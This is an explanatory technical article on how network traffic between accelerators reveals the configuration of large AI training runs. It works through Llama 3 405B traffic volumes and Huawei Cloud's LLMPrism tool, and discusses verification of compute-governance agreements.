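# What traffic between accelerators reveals about how an AI training run is configured

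## How accelerators exchange data during training, and where the traffic can be measured

Developers train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of machine learning. A single accelerator has too little memory to hold such a model during training and is too slow to finish in a useful time. Developers therefore divide the job among hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which exchange intermediate results throughout the run.

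The exchange repeats at every training step, and its pattern follows from the job's configuration: the number of accelerators, how the developer groups them, how much data they process at once and the dimensions of the model. Anyone who can measure which accelerators send how much to which others, and when, can infer much of the configuration without reading the data. Cloud companies already do this to find faults in training jobs whose layout their customers keep private. Researchers in AI governance are interested because an outside inspector might use traffic to check that a data centre keeps to an agreed rule, such as a ban on large-scale training.

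### Why one accelerator is not enough

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. For each parameter, the hardware must store the current value, a gradient (a measure of how changing the parameter would change the model's error) and some running averages that the update rule uses. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these items alone would fill the memory of 102 Nvidia H100 accelerators, at 80 gigabytes each. Finishing the run in 60 days would take far more H100s, about 18,500 by the same paper's estimate. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

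Much smaller models also take a long time to train on one chip. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, would take more than three years on a single GPU, extrapolating from runs of the far smaller GPT-2.

In each training step, the software takes a batch of text, typically one to ten million tokens, and splits it into micro-batches small enough to fit in memory. In the forward pass, a micro-batch goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts the next token at every position. The values passed from one layer to the next are called activations. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients. Each accelerator adds up its gradients over successive micro-batches. After the whole batch has gone through, accelerators that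 worked on different text combine their sums, the software updates every parameter, and the next step begins.

### Scale-up and scale-out networks

Accelerators in a training cluster exchange data over at least two networks, which differ greatly in speed. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a server or, in newer systems, within a rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink, and many servers add a switching chip, NVSwitch, that lets every accelerator reach every other. The scale-out network connects servers or racks, usually over InfiniBand, a dedicated high-performance network, or Ethernet with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card move data between two machines' memories with little involvement from their processors.

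In the test cluster used in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), connections between accelerators are eight times as fast inside a server as between servers. Each server holds eight Nvidia Hopper-generation accelerators, connected to one another at 400 gigabytes per second. Each accelerator also has its own network card for traffic between servers, which runs at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second.

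A training cluster also loads training text and saves copies of the partly trained model (checkpoints) at intervals. Operators often put this ordinary data-centre traffic on a separate frontend network. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has two physically separate networks, one for exchanges between accelerators and one for datasets, checkpoints and management. This separation makes the training traffic easier to measure, because the network between accelerators carries almost nothing else.

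### The operations and the kinds of parallelism

The simplest exchange is a point-to-point transfer, a message from one accelerator to one other. Most of the rest are collective operations, in which every member of a group of accelerators takes part:

- In an all-reduce, each member starts with a block of numbers and every member ends with the sum of all the blocks.
- In a reduce-scatter, the group computes the same sum but each member ends with only one slice of it.
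- In an all-gather, each member starts with a slice and every member ends with the whole.
- In an all-to-all, every member sends a different block to every other member.

These definitions specify what data each member has at the end, while a software library, such as Nvidia's NCCL, determines who sends to whom along the way. For large blocks, the usual all-reduce is a ring. The library arranges the members in a circle and cuts the block into as many slices as there are members. Each member passes a slice to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on, until every member holds one fully summed slice (a reduce-scatter). These slices then go round the circle until everyone has all of them (an all-gather). A group of four needs six rounds. Although all four contribute to the sum, data moves only between neighbours on the ring. For small blocks, the library can use a tree,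 which needs fewer rounds. Partial sums go up the tree to a root, and the total comes back down. The traffic pattern therefore depends on the library's choice of algorithm as well as the developer's choice of groups.

Developers divide the work in four main ways and usually combine several.

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes different text. The copies have to apply the same update, so they combine their gradients with an all-reduce once per step. This exchange is large because there is one gradient for every parameter, but it is infrequent enough that it can work over slower links, and it commonly runs over the scale-out network. Some systems replace the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, which lets each accelerator store only part of the gradients and the optimizer's running averages.

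Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across accelerators. Each accelerator then has only a partial result, and the group has to combine these before the computation can continue. The standard method does this with four all-reduces per layer for every micro-batch, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Li and colleagues count six, because their software saves memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them later. The accelerators mostly wait during these all-reduces, so developers keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up network, usually inside one server.

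Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers, called stages, on different accelerators. For every micro-batch, a stage sends its activations forward to the next stage and later receives gradients back. These point-to-point transfers are small enough to send over the scale-out network.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only one or a few of them. It places the experts on different accelerators. An all-to-all exchange before each expert layer sends tokens to their experts, another afterwards returns the results, and the backward pass adds two more. Unlike the other exchanges, these vary in size from one batch to the next, because the model's routing of tokens changes with the input. Delays slow training here too, which favours the scale-up network, but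 a group of experts can easily need more accelerators than one server holds. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small model with 128 experts on 128 GPUs, which took up 16 servers.

Training can also use more specialized kinds of parallelism, including two listed in *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Sequence parallelism is a refinement of tensor parallelism that uses all-gathers and reduce-scatters. Context parallelism divides a long text among groups of accelerators, which exchange data at each attention layer, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

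### An example with 64 accelerators

Li and colleagues measured the traffic between every pair of GPUs in a job training a language model with 39 billion parameters. The job ran on 64 GPUs in eight servers of eight, with tensor parallelism 8, pipeline parallelism 2 and data parallelism 4. These three sizes multiply to 64 because every GPU has one place in each kind of group.

The servers are numbered 1 to 8, as are the accelerators within each server. Servers 1 to 4 hold the first half of the model's layers, and servers 5 to 8 hold the second half. Each server is one tensor group, so there are four copies of the model, each spread over two servers.

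| Group | Who belongs to it | How many | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor | All eight accelerators of one server | 8 groups of 8 | Scale-up |
| Data | Accelerators in the same position in servers 1–4, or in servers 5–8 | 16 groups of 4 | Scale-out |
| Pipeline | Accelerators in the same position in servers 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, or 4 and 8 | 32 pairs | Scale-out |

Accelerator 3 in server 2, for instance, shares a tensor group with the seven others in its server. It combines gradients with accelerator 3 in servers 1, 3 and 4, and exchanges activations and their gradients with accelerator 3 in server 6. It therefore has 11 partners out of a possible 63. Across the whole job, 352 of the 2,016 possible pairs share a group, and only 128 of those pairs are in different servers. With ring all-reduces, even fewer pairs send data, because each member of a data group sends only to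 its neighbour. The first and last stages also exchange data to keep their copies of the embedding table (the list that turns tokens into vectors) in agreement. With two stages, this exchange runs between the same pairs as the pipeline transfers, so it adds no new pairs.

The timing is just as regular. The 39-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, 24 per stage. With four all-reduces per layer, each server performs 96 per micro-batch, or 144 with recomputation. Each pipeline pair makes one transfer in each direction per micro-batch. The data groups exchange nothing until the end of the step, when they perform their all-reduce. Li and colleagues describe the result as an on-off pattern in which bursts of traffic alternate with computation, and the lengths of both repeat throughout the run.

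They also trained the same model on the same number of GPUs with pipeline, tensor and data parallelism all set to 4. The map now showed twice as many tensor groups, each half the size, and less of the data-parallel traffic crossed between servers. From this and similar runs they concluded that the configuration of a dense model (one without experts) is enough to draw the map before the job starts. Inferring the configuration from the map is harder because different configurations can share features and most measuring points miss part of the map.

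### Rail-optimised wiring

In the example, every transfer between servers connects accelerators in the same position. Cluster designers take advantage of this with rail-optimised wiring, which connects all the accelerators in position 1 to the same switch or set of switches, all those in position 2 to another, and so on. Each of these groups of accelerators is called a rail. The 64-accelerator job would have eight rails of eight, and each scale-out transfer would stay within one rail. Another layer of switches, the spine, connects the rails to each other for jobs that need it. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives ByteDance's network of more than 10,000 GPUs as a production example.

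Wang and colleagues asked whether the spine is necessary. They calculated the traffic of dense models on up to 3,072 GPUs, using published configurations, and found that over 99% of GPU pairs exchange no data. This share is higher than in the 64-accelerator example because each accelerator still communicates with only a few others as the cluster grows. Their "rail-only" design leaves out the spine, and the AMD cluster mentioned above follows this design.

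Expert parallelism is the exception because its all-to-all exchange can send data between any two accelerators. On a rail-only network, a message to an accelerator at a different position in another server first crosses the scale-up network to the accelerator at that position in the sender's own server, then travels along that accelerator's rail. Wang and colleagues estimate that this detour makes the all-to-all take 8% to 11% longer. A switch on the rail receives the message from the forwarding accelerator, so its records may not identify the accelerator that produced the data.

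### Measuring points, from cabling to taps

The coarsest evidence is the physical cabling, which limits how accelerators can work together but doesn't show what they are doing on a given day. An inspector on site can establish how many accelerators have fast links to one another, and that number is the maximum size of a tightly connected job. The building's owner controls the cables, but large changes to them are hard to hide from someone on site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that auditors need information about the cabling to judge whether a developer's reported measurements are complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes wiring chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links outside it, so that large training runs would take something like 100 times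 longer.

Byte counters on network cards and switch ports rise as data passes through them. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Port Counters* defines running totals of the data that each port has sent and received, and NVIDIA's *high frequency primary telemetry fields* includes the amount per sampling period. Neither reading includes a destination. In the 64-accelerator example, a card's total would mix pipeline and data-parallel traffic, and only the timing could separate them. The network's operator reads the switch ports, but the card's own RDMA counters are available only as files on the server, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Interface*, so whoever administers the server controls what an outsider would receive from them.

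The same weakness applies to the NVLink counters on the accelerator, which monitoring software on the server reads. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists a throughput value for each of up to 18 links and one for the total, and NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists rates summed over all links. These counters cover tensor-parallel traffic, which normally never reaches a network card. But where the links lead to an NVSwitch, a link's total does not show which accelerator the data was exchanged with. Getting more than totals is difficult because, as Avesani and colleagues point out, NVLink is proprietary and inspecting its individual packets takes specialised hardware.

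Flow records from switches also show which accelerators exchange data with each other. A flow record is a log entry for one transfer. In *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), it contains the start time, source, destination, size, duration and the switches along the way. The cloud provider runs the switches and holds these records. Customers who rent the machines often decline to say how many a job uses or how they have divided it, but they can't control what is logged. The provider has no record of traffic inside each server. In the 64-accelerator job, that traffic accounts for 224 of the 352 communicating pairs, which are all the pairs used for tensor parallelism.

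Mirrored packets give more detail than flow records, which are often built from them. The switch copies packets, or only the relevant portions of them, from one of its ports to a storage server. The network's operator controls this too. On Ethernet with RDMA, standard packet-inspection tools can read the copies, including the sequence and timing of packets within a transfer. They can also read the contents if the switch copies enough of each packet and the contents aren't encrypted.

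A network tap is a separate device on the link that copies or processes all the traffic that passes. Of the measurement points listed here, only the tap can be outside the control of both the developer and the cloud provider. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) envisage taps that both sides inspect before installation and that show signs of any tampering. They consider taps on the links between chips very hard to build, because these links carry terabytes per second and the chip's maker would have to redesign the hardware to fit a tap. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and use more open standards, but taps there miss traffic that stays inside a server. At either location, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to sample the data or process it immediately.

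In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place network taps on the data centre's connection to the outside world, to stop anyone from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work. When a training job runs within one site, its gradients and activations do not cross that connection, so only taps on the internal network would capture them.

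### The verification problem

In terms that Baker and colleagues take from computer security, the prover claims to follow a rule about its accelerators and the verifier checks the claim. The prover could be a company or a government, and the verifier a public body or a third party. The rule might be "no large-scale training here", where Baker and colleagues use large-scale to mean thousands of chips for several months. The verifier cannot simply accept the prover's own counters, because a prover that breaks the rule has a strong incentive to falsify them. The prover may be unwilling to hand over complete traffic records, because even for a permitted job, accurate records would reveal how many accelerators it used, how it grouped them and roughly how large the model's layers are. The two sides therefore need a measurement that the prover cannot fake and that distinguishes a permitted job from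 a forbidden one while disclosing as little as possible about the configuration.

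## Calculating the traffic of a known training run: Llama 3 405B

If a training run's configuration is public, a few multiplications give the number of bytes each accelerator sends per step. Developers rarely publish enough for this, and Avesani and colleagues point out that reports on recent models often omit how the developer divided the work and what network it used. Meta is an exception. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the group sizes and dimensions for Llama 3.1 405B, and *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds most of the missing detail.

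The run is documented, but it dates from 2024. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a communication library that Meta built for Llama 4, which can serve more than 100,000 GPUs. The formulas below work at any scale for dense models, but they leave out the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models.

### The published configuration

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 16,384 H100s, eight per server |
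| Tensor group | 8 |
| Pipeline group | 16 |
| Data group | 128 |
| Layers | 126 |
| Hidden size (length of the vector that represents each token between layers) | 16,384 |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens |
| Sequences per step | 16 per copy of the model |
| Number formats | 16 bits for activations and parameters, 32 bits for summing gradients across copies |

Each tensor group fills one server, and 16 servers in a pipeline hold one copy of the model. The 16,384 accelerators therefore hold 128 copies, which together process 2,048 sequences, or 16.8 million tokens, per step.

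Meta split the model into 128 chunks and assigned them to the 16 pipeline stages in rotation, so stage 1 holds chunks 1, 17, 33 and so on. Each chunk is a single layer, except that the first contains only the embedding table and the last only the output computation. This interleaving reduces the time that stages spend waiting for one another, but every micro-batch passes through the 16 stages eight times.

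Meta's figures imply that a micro-batch is one sequence. In an interleaved pipeline, the ratio of idle time to computing time is (p − 1)/(m × v), where p is the number of stages, m the number of micro-batches and v the number of chunks per stage. Chu and colleagues report 12% idle time when each copy processes 16 sequences per step. The formula gives 15/(16 × 8), or 11.7%, with one sequence per micro-batch, and 23% with two.

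The calculation is for one accelerator in a middle stage, where each accelerator holds an eighth of each of the stage's eight layers. It includes only bytes sent, but an accelerator receives about as many in these exchanges.

### Tensor-parallel traffic

The tensor group repeatedly combines a block of activations, with one vector for every token in the micro-batch. The size of the block is

micro-batch size × sequence length × hidden size × bytes per number,

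which for Llama is 1 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 2, or 268 megabytes (MB).

In a ring all-reduce among t members, each member sends t − 1 slices during the reduce-scatter half and another t − 1 during the all-gather half. Each slice is 1/t of the block, so each member sends 2(t − 1)/t times the block. In a group of eight, that is 1.75 times the block, or 470 MB per all-reduce. Each layer requires four all-reduces for each micro-batch. With eight layers and 16 micro-batches, the accelerator takes part in 512 all-reduces per step and sends 240.5 gigabytes (GB).

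Li and colleagues count six all-reduces per layer when software recomputes activations, and at that count the total would be 361 GB. Meta had enough memory to avoid recomputation, partly because it removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last, which is why the model has 126 layers instead of 128.

Meta's software also replaces each all-reduce with a separate all-gather and reduce-scatter. Chu and colleagues count four of these operations per layer. If those four are for the forward pass and the backward pass needs four more, the number of operations doubles to 1,024, but the total bytes are the same as for four all-reduces.

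### Pipeline-parallel traffic

An ordinary pipeline needs one transfer in each direction per micro-batch between neighbouring stages. Llama's interleaved pipeline needs eight, one for each boundary between chunks, so with 16 micro-batches a middle-stage accelerator makes 8 × 16 = 128 transfers forward and 128 back.

The size of each transfer depends on how the accelerators store the activations. Li and colleagues assume that each accelerator sends the whole block, which for Llama would mean 256 transfers of 268 MB, or 68.7 GB. But with the all-gather and reduce-scatter form of tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds only an eighth of the block between layers. It can send just that slice to its counterpart in the next server, reducing each transfer to 33.6 MB and the total to 8.6 GB.

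The smaller figure, 8.6 GB, is more likely. Chu and colleagues describe pipeline traffic as comparable in volume to data-parallel traffic (19 GB) and similar to context-parallel traffic (about 16 GB in the later training stage that used it). Both are closer to 8.6 GB than to 68.7 GB.

### Data-parallel traffic and the effect of sharding

The volume of data-parallel traffic depends on how many parameters the accelerator holds. Llama's published dimensions give 3.19 billion parameters per layer, with 0.57 billion in the attention part and 2.62 billion in the feed-forward part. The accelerator holds an eighth of each of eight layers, which also comes to 3.19 billion parameters. At four bytes each, the gradients occupy 12.75 GB.

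In plain data parallelism, the 128 accelerators that hold the same parameters would combine these gradients with a ring all-reduce. In a group of n accelerators, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the gradient bytes it holds. With n = 128, the factor is 1.98, so each accelerator would send 25.3 GB.

Meta used sharded data parallelism, which replaces the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter of the gradients and an all-gather of the updated parameters. Each member sends (n − 1)/n times 12.75 GB, or 12.65 GB, in the reduce-scatter. The parameters need only two bytes each, so each member sends 6.33 GB in the all-gather. The total is 19.0 GB, a quarter less than with the plain all-reduce. The saving comes entirely from sending the parameters in a narrower format than the gradients.

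Some developers go further and have each accelerator discard most of the parameters after use, then gather them again when needed. This saves memory but adds at least one more all-gather per step, or 6.3 GB. If the software gathered the parameters again for both the forward and backward pass of every micro-batch, the all-gathers alone would total about 200 GB. Meta kept the parameters in memory to avoid this extra traffic.

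### Bytes and timing for one step

| Traffic | Network | Operations per step | Data per operation | Total sent | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor | Scale-up | 512 all-reduces, or 1,024 half-operations | 268 MB | 240.5 GB | Throughout the step, as each layer runs |
| Pipeline | Scale-out | 256 transfers | 33.6 MB | 8.6 GB | About every 15 ms in the forward pass and 30 ms in the backward pass |
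| Data: all-gather of parameters | Scale-out | 8 | 0.80 GB | 6.3 GB | During the forward pass |
| Data: reduce-scatter of gradients | Scale-out | 8 | 1.59 GB | 12.7 GB | During the backward pass |

The counts are eight if each chunk has one all-gather and one reduce-scatter. This assumption fits Chu and colleagues' account, in which all of these operations overlap with other work except the first all-gather and the last reduce-scatter.

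The times come from the speed Meta reported, 400 trillion operations per second per accelerator. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 405 billion parameters and 16.8 million tokens, that is 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16,384 accelerators finish in about 6.2 seconds. This estimate leaves out attention, which adds a few per cent. After subtracting the idle time, each of the 128 combinations of layer and micro-batch takes about 43 milliseconds, a third of it in the forward pass.

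At full speed, a network card would send its 27.6 GB in 0.55 seconds, so it is idle for most of the step. The tensor traffic would take 0.6 seconds at 400 gigabytes per second, the speed of Li and colleagues' test servers, but it takes longer in practice.

Tensor parallelism accounts for 90% of the bytes, while Li and colleagues found more than 99% in their own runs. The share is lower for Llama partly because its data groups have 128 members, where most of those in Li's runs had two, which almost doubles the all-reduce factor. Llama's gradients also use 32 bits instead of 16, it doesn't use recomputation, and its interleaving multiplies the pipeline transfers. In both cases, an observer who can measure only the scale-out network misses most of the traffic.

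The traffic an observer sees also depends on where in the scale-out network they measure it. Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) explains that the company's scheduler keeps tensor traffic within a rack and pipeline traffic within a zone of the network, and allows only data-parallel traffic to cross between buildings. Llama's cluster consisted of pods of 3,072 accelerators, each large enough for 24 copies of the model. The 128 copies therefore occupied at least six pods, and the switches connecting the pods would have carried mostly data-parallel traffic.

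Flow records would not match the table's operation counts directly, because Meta's library opened 16 network flows between each pair of communicating GPUs to spread the load over different paths. The total number of bytes stays the same, but an observer has to add up the flows before comparing them with the formulas.

### How well the formulas match measurements

These volumes are calculated rather than measured. Li and colleagues tested similar formulas on models with 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, trained on up to 64 GPUs of three types. For the three largest models, with 39, 76 and 145 billion parameters, the calculated bytes per step closely matched the measured ones.

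Times are harder to predict than bytes. Li and colleagues report about 95% accuracy for computing time, communication time, idle time and the share of each step spent on communication. For a small mixture-of-experts model, the error was 8% to 10%. Their predictions relied on two measured inputs, the fraction of its peak speed that a GPU achieves and the network's actual bandwidth. Both come from short benchmarks on the same hardware, and the benchmark for the first runs on a single GPU. An outsider without such hardware would have to guess both values.

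The same group had published a smaller study the year before, *Understanding Communication Characteristics of Distributed Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), with about 90% accuracy. It listed the messages that one GPU exchanged in a single step of training a 3-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, with tensor parallelism 2, pipeline parallelism 4 and data parallelism 4. The GPU took part in 680 tensor-parallel all-reduces. The model's 54 layers do not divide evenly among four pipeline stages, and using the average of 13.5 layers per stage, with six all-reduces per layer and eight micro-batches, gives 648. If this GPU's stage had 14 layers, and each micro-batch needed one extra all-reduce, probably for the embedding table, the count would be exactly 680.

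Karfakis and colleagues tested a more detailed model of computation and communication on 124 cases, including some that ran trained AI models rather than training them. Its predicted run times were off by 10.0% on average. Its network predictions were within 8% of the results from a packet-by-packet simulator, which is a weaker test than a comparison with a real network.

None of these tests came close to using 16,384 accelerators. Li and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold for larger jobs because data-parallel exchanges take up so little of each step, and they saw no congestion between servers on their Hopper cluster. Chu and colleagues did see congestion at Meta's scale, where reduce-scatters of gradients slowed the pipeline transfers. Congestion delays data but doesn't change how much the job has to send, so the byte totals for Llama are more reliable than the times.

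### Working backwards from a measured list

An observer who has measured the traffic volumes can use the same formulas to try to work out the configuration. The observer first has to sort the traffic by type, which Jiang and colleagues automate using flow records. The 2024 list is already sorted, so it is a good test of what an observer can determine from the volumes.

The GPU had 16 pipeline messages in the step. The pipeline was not interleaved, so each micro-batch accounted for two messages, one in each direction, and the step therefore had eight micro-batches. Dividing the 680 tensor-parallel all-reduces by eight gives 85 per micro-batch, which fits 14 layers with six all-reduces each, plus one more.

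Its data-parallel message was 741 MB. The list uses binary megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes, so at two bytes per number the GPU held 388 million parameters. A separate 96 MB message synchronised the embedding table, which accounts for 50 million of these. The remaining 338 million are half of the parameters in the stage's 14 layers, because the tensor group has two members, so each layer has about 48 million. A layer of the standard design has about 12h² parameters, where h is the hidden size, which gives h ≈ 2,006, compared with the true value of 2,000.

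Each tensor and pipeline message was 125 MB, or 65.5 million two-byte numbers. Dividing by a hidden size of 2,000 gives 32,768 tokens per micro-batch. The run used 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, but 16 sequences of 2,048 would have produced messages of the same size.

### Parameters and group size in the Llama run

For Llama, the most direct result is the number of parameters per accelerator. If the data group is large, a reduce-scatter volume of 12.65 GB at four bytes per number means about 3.2 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, it would mean 6.3 billion.

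The all-gather is half the size of the reduce-scatter, so each parameter takes up half as many bytes as each gradient. The gradients could be 32-bit and the parameters 16-bit, or the gradients 16-bit and the parameters 8-bit. To tell which, the observer needs to know something about the hardware or the developer's software.

Timing shows whether the job uses sharding. In Llama's case, a third of the 19.0 GB belongs to the forward pass. A plain all-reduce of 16-bit gradients for 4.8 billion parameters would produce the same total, but none of it would belong to the forward pass.

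Traffic volume is almost useless for finding the size of a large data group. The factor (n − 1)/n is 0.5 for a group of two and 0.875 for a group of eight, but 0.984 for 64 and 0.992 for 128. Meta ran the same model on 8,192 accelerators with 64 copies, for which the formula gives 18.8 GB per step instead of 19.0 GB. A measurement would have to be accurate to better than 1% to tell these configurations apart.

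An observer can resolve this with the traffic matrix by following a ring from neighbour to neighbour and counting its members. If the observer can measure individual messages, the size of the slices sent in each round is another clue, since each slice is 1/n of the data in a ring of n members. For Llama's reduce-scatters, slices would be 12.5 MB with 128 members and 25 MB with 64. However, communication libraries often cut slices into smaller pieces, so counting along the ring is more reliable.

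An observer who knows the size of the data group can calculate the size of the model. The job has 16,384 accelerators and 128 copies of the model, so each copy occupies 128 accelerators. At 3.19 billion parameters per accelerator, that gives 408 billion parameters, slightly above the true figure because the first and last stages hold less than the others. An observer who thought the data group had 64 members would calculate about 816 billion.

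### Layers, hidden size and tokens

The model's internal dimensions are harder to recover because the formulas contain them only as products. A 268 MB block of two-byte numbers means that micro-batch size times sequence length times hidden size is 134 million. At four all-reduces per layer, the 512 all-reduces mean that the number of layers per accelerator times the number of micro-batches is 128. With recomputation, there would be six all-reduces per layer and the product would be 85.3, which is impossible because it must be a whole number. The count of pipeline messages gave the number of micro-batches directly in the 3-billion-parameter run, but in Llama's interleaved pipeline it gives only the number of micro-batches times the number of chunks, which is also 128.

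The parameter count adds one more equation, with about 12h² parameters per layer. This approximation works well for Llama, whose attention part is smaller than in the standard design and whose feed-forward part is larger by nearly the same amount. But there are still several solutions with round numbers:

| Layers per accelerator | Micro-batches per step | Hidden size | Tokens per micro-batch | Implied speed (trillion operations per second) |
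| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64 | 32,768 | 4,096 | About 800 |
| 8 (Llama) | 16 | 16,384 | 8,192 | About 400 |
| 32 | 4 | 8,192 | 16,384 | About 200 |

With one layer per chunk, all three produce the same tensor, pipeline and data-parallel volumes, to within about 1%. They also have the same number of tensor and pipeline messages and the same idle fraction. But the models would have 32, 128 and 512 layers if every chunk held one.

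The length of the step helps to separate the solutions, because each processes a different number of tokens in the same 6.2 seconds. The last column shows how fast each accelerator would have to work. An H100's peak speed in this format is 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta achieved 38% to 43% of it after careful tuning. The two-layer solution would need over 80%, which is implausible, but the 32-layer solution would need only 20%, which could be the result of an inefficient job.

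The number of data-parallel operations is a better clue. A step has two, eight or 32 reduce-scatters if the software runs one per chunk, but the software may combine or split them. PyTorch's standard tool for data parallelism, for example, merges small gradients into buckets of 25 MB.

### Batch size and sequence length

An observer with the correct hidden size still knows only that a micro-batch has 8,192 tokens, which could be one sequence of 8,192 or two of 4,096. In principle, the observer could tell these apart by timing, because attention takes more arithmetic per token in longer sequences. For Llama, attention adds about 8% to a layer's other arithmetic at 8,192 tokens and 4% at 4,096, but this difference is smaller than the roughly 5% error in Li and colleagues' predicted times. Meta's software also prevents tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, so the amount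 of arithmetic varies with the text. The observer would need other information to resolve the ambiguity.

Very long sequences are easier to recognise. In the last stage of pre-training, Meta used sequences of 131,072 tokens on the same 16,384 accelerators, with context parallelism 16 and data parallelism 8. Each accelerator still processed 8,192 tokens at a time, so its tensor and pipeline volumes did not change. Its data-parallel volume also stayed the same, because the 16 × 8 = 128 accelerators that held the same parameters still had to combine their gradients.

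The added traffic comes from context parallelism. At each attention layer, the 16 members of a context group share keys and values, two sets of vectors that attention computes for every token, through an all-gather. In the backward pass, they combine the corresponding gradients with a reduce-scatter. Given Llama's dimensions, each operation involves 67 MB, and the 256 operations in a step add 16.1 GB. The tensor group already fills the server, so this traffic uses the scale-out network and raises a card's total from 27.6 to 43.7 GB.

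### With only the scale-out network

An observer who can't measure traffic inside the servers can't determine the size of the tensor group from the pipeline transfers. These show only the 33.6 MB slice, which is the activation block divided by the size of the group. If tensor parallelism stays within one server, the group has at most eight accelerators, but a group of four with a block half as large would produce the same slices as a group of eight. The observer also can't count the tensor-parallel operations, so they can't tell how many layers a chunk contains.

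Estimating total model size requires only the data-parallel volume, the number format, the number of accelerators in the job and the number of model copies. An observer can get the volume and both counts from records of traffic between servers, if they can work out which accelerators belong to the job and which transfers are data-parallel.

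## Recovering parallelism from switch records: Huawei Cloud's LLMPrism

LLMPrism is a program that works out which accelerators belong to the same job and which of their transfers are data-parallel. Jiang and colleagues at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built it to diagnose slow training jobs, which requires recovering much of the configuration first. Its only input from the job is the flow records of the provider's switches. It needs the source and destination of every transfer, unlike Alibaba Cloud's SkeletonHunter, which the next section covers.

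### Why a provider wants to know the configuration

Large training jobs break down often. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of 419 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 pre-training, or about one every three hours. Faults that only slow down one accelerator also hold up others, because each member of a ring waits for its neighbour's slice. The delay spreads to the accelerator's whole group, and then to every other group that shares a member with it.

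This waiting also makes the cause hard to find. Deng and colleagues describe a failure in which a defective GPU left every accelerator in the job stuck on network communication at almost the same moment, and no machine reported an error. The job timed out after ten minutes. Engineers could reproduce the fault only by running a test model on several machines for more than six hours.

To trace such a fault, an engineer needs to know which accelerators were waiting for which others, and that depends on the parallel groups. ByteDance gets this information from inside its jobs with Mycroft, a system that modifies the communication library NCCL to log the group, operation type and message size. Mycroft identifies the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60% of cases.

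A cloud provider can't easily do the same because its customers control the software on the machines they rent, but it has the flow records from its switches. If it can recover the groups from these records, it can compare accelerators that should be doing the same work, such as the members of one data group, and look for one that lags.

The addresses in a flow record belong to network cards. According to *DMuon-2* (2026), each GPU in a typical cluster has its own card, so a card's address usually identifies a GPU. The provider also knows which server each card is in.

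### Finding the accelerators in a job

LLMPrism first groups accelerators that exchange traffic into clusters. If A sends data to B and B sends data to C, all three go into one cluster. Unrelated jobs don't need to exchange data, so a cluster should never contain accelerators from two jobs.

But one job can produce several clusters. In the 64-accelerator example, every transfer between servers connects accelerators in the same position, and traffic between positions stays on NVLink. The switch records therefore produce eight clusters of eight accelerators, one cluster for each position.

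The second step joins clusters that occupy the same servers. All eight clusters occupy servers 1 to 8, so LLMPrism combines them into one job of 64 accelerators. This step uses the physical layout to make up for the missing NVLink records. It assumes that jobs don't share servers, so it could merge the jobs of two customers who each rented half the accelerators in the same servers.

### Labelling each pair

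LLMPrism next identifies what each communicating pair is doing. It divides the pair's flows into training steps using change-point detection, a statistical method for finding when the behaviour of a series of measurements changes. A training job repeats the same pattern of bursts and pauses at every step, so these change points can mark where one step ends and the next begins.

LLMPrism then compares the sizes of the flows within a step. It labels the pair pipeline-parallel if the flows are all the same size and data-parallel if they have several sizes.

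The pipeline half of the rule follows from the formulas in the previous section, because every activation block and every gradient that comes back has the same dimensions. In the example, the hidden size is 8,192 and sequences are 2,048 tokens long. With one sequence per micro-batch and two bytes per number, every pipeline transfer would be 33.6 MB in both directions.

Data-parallel exchanges produce more varied sizes, partly because software often splits the gradients into buckets of unequal size. With sharding, the parameters and gradients can also use different number formats, as in the Llama run, where the slices would be about 6 MB in the all-gathers and 12 MB in the reduce-scatters. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the NCCL library also divides each collective operation among parallel channels and then into chunks, and the last chunk can be smaller than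 the others.

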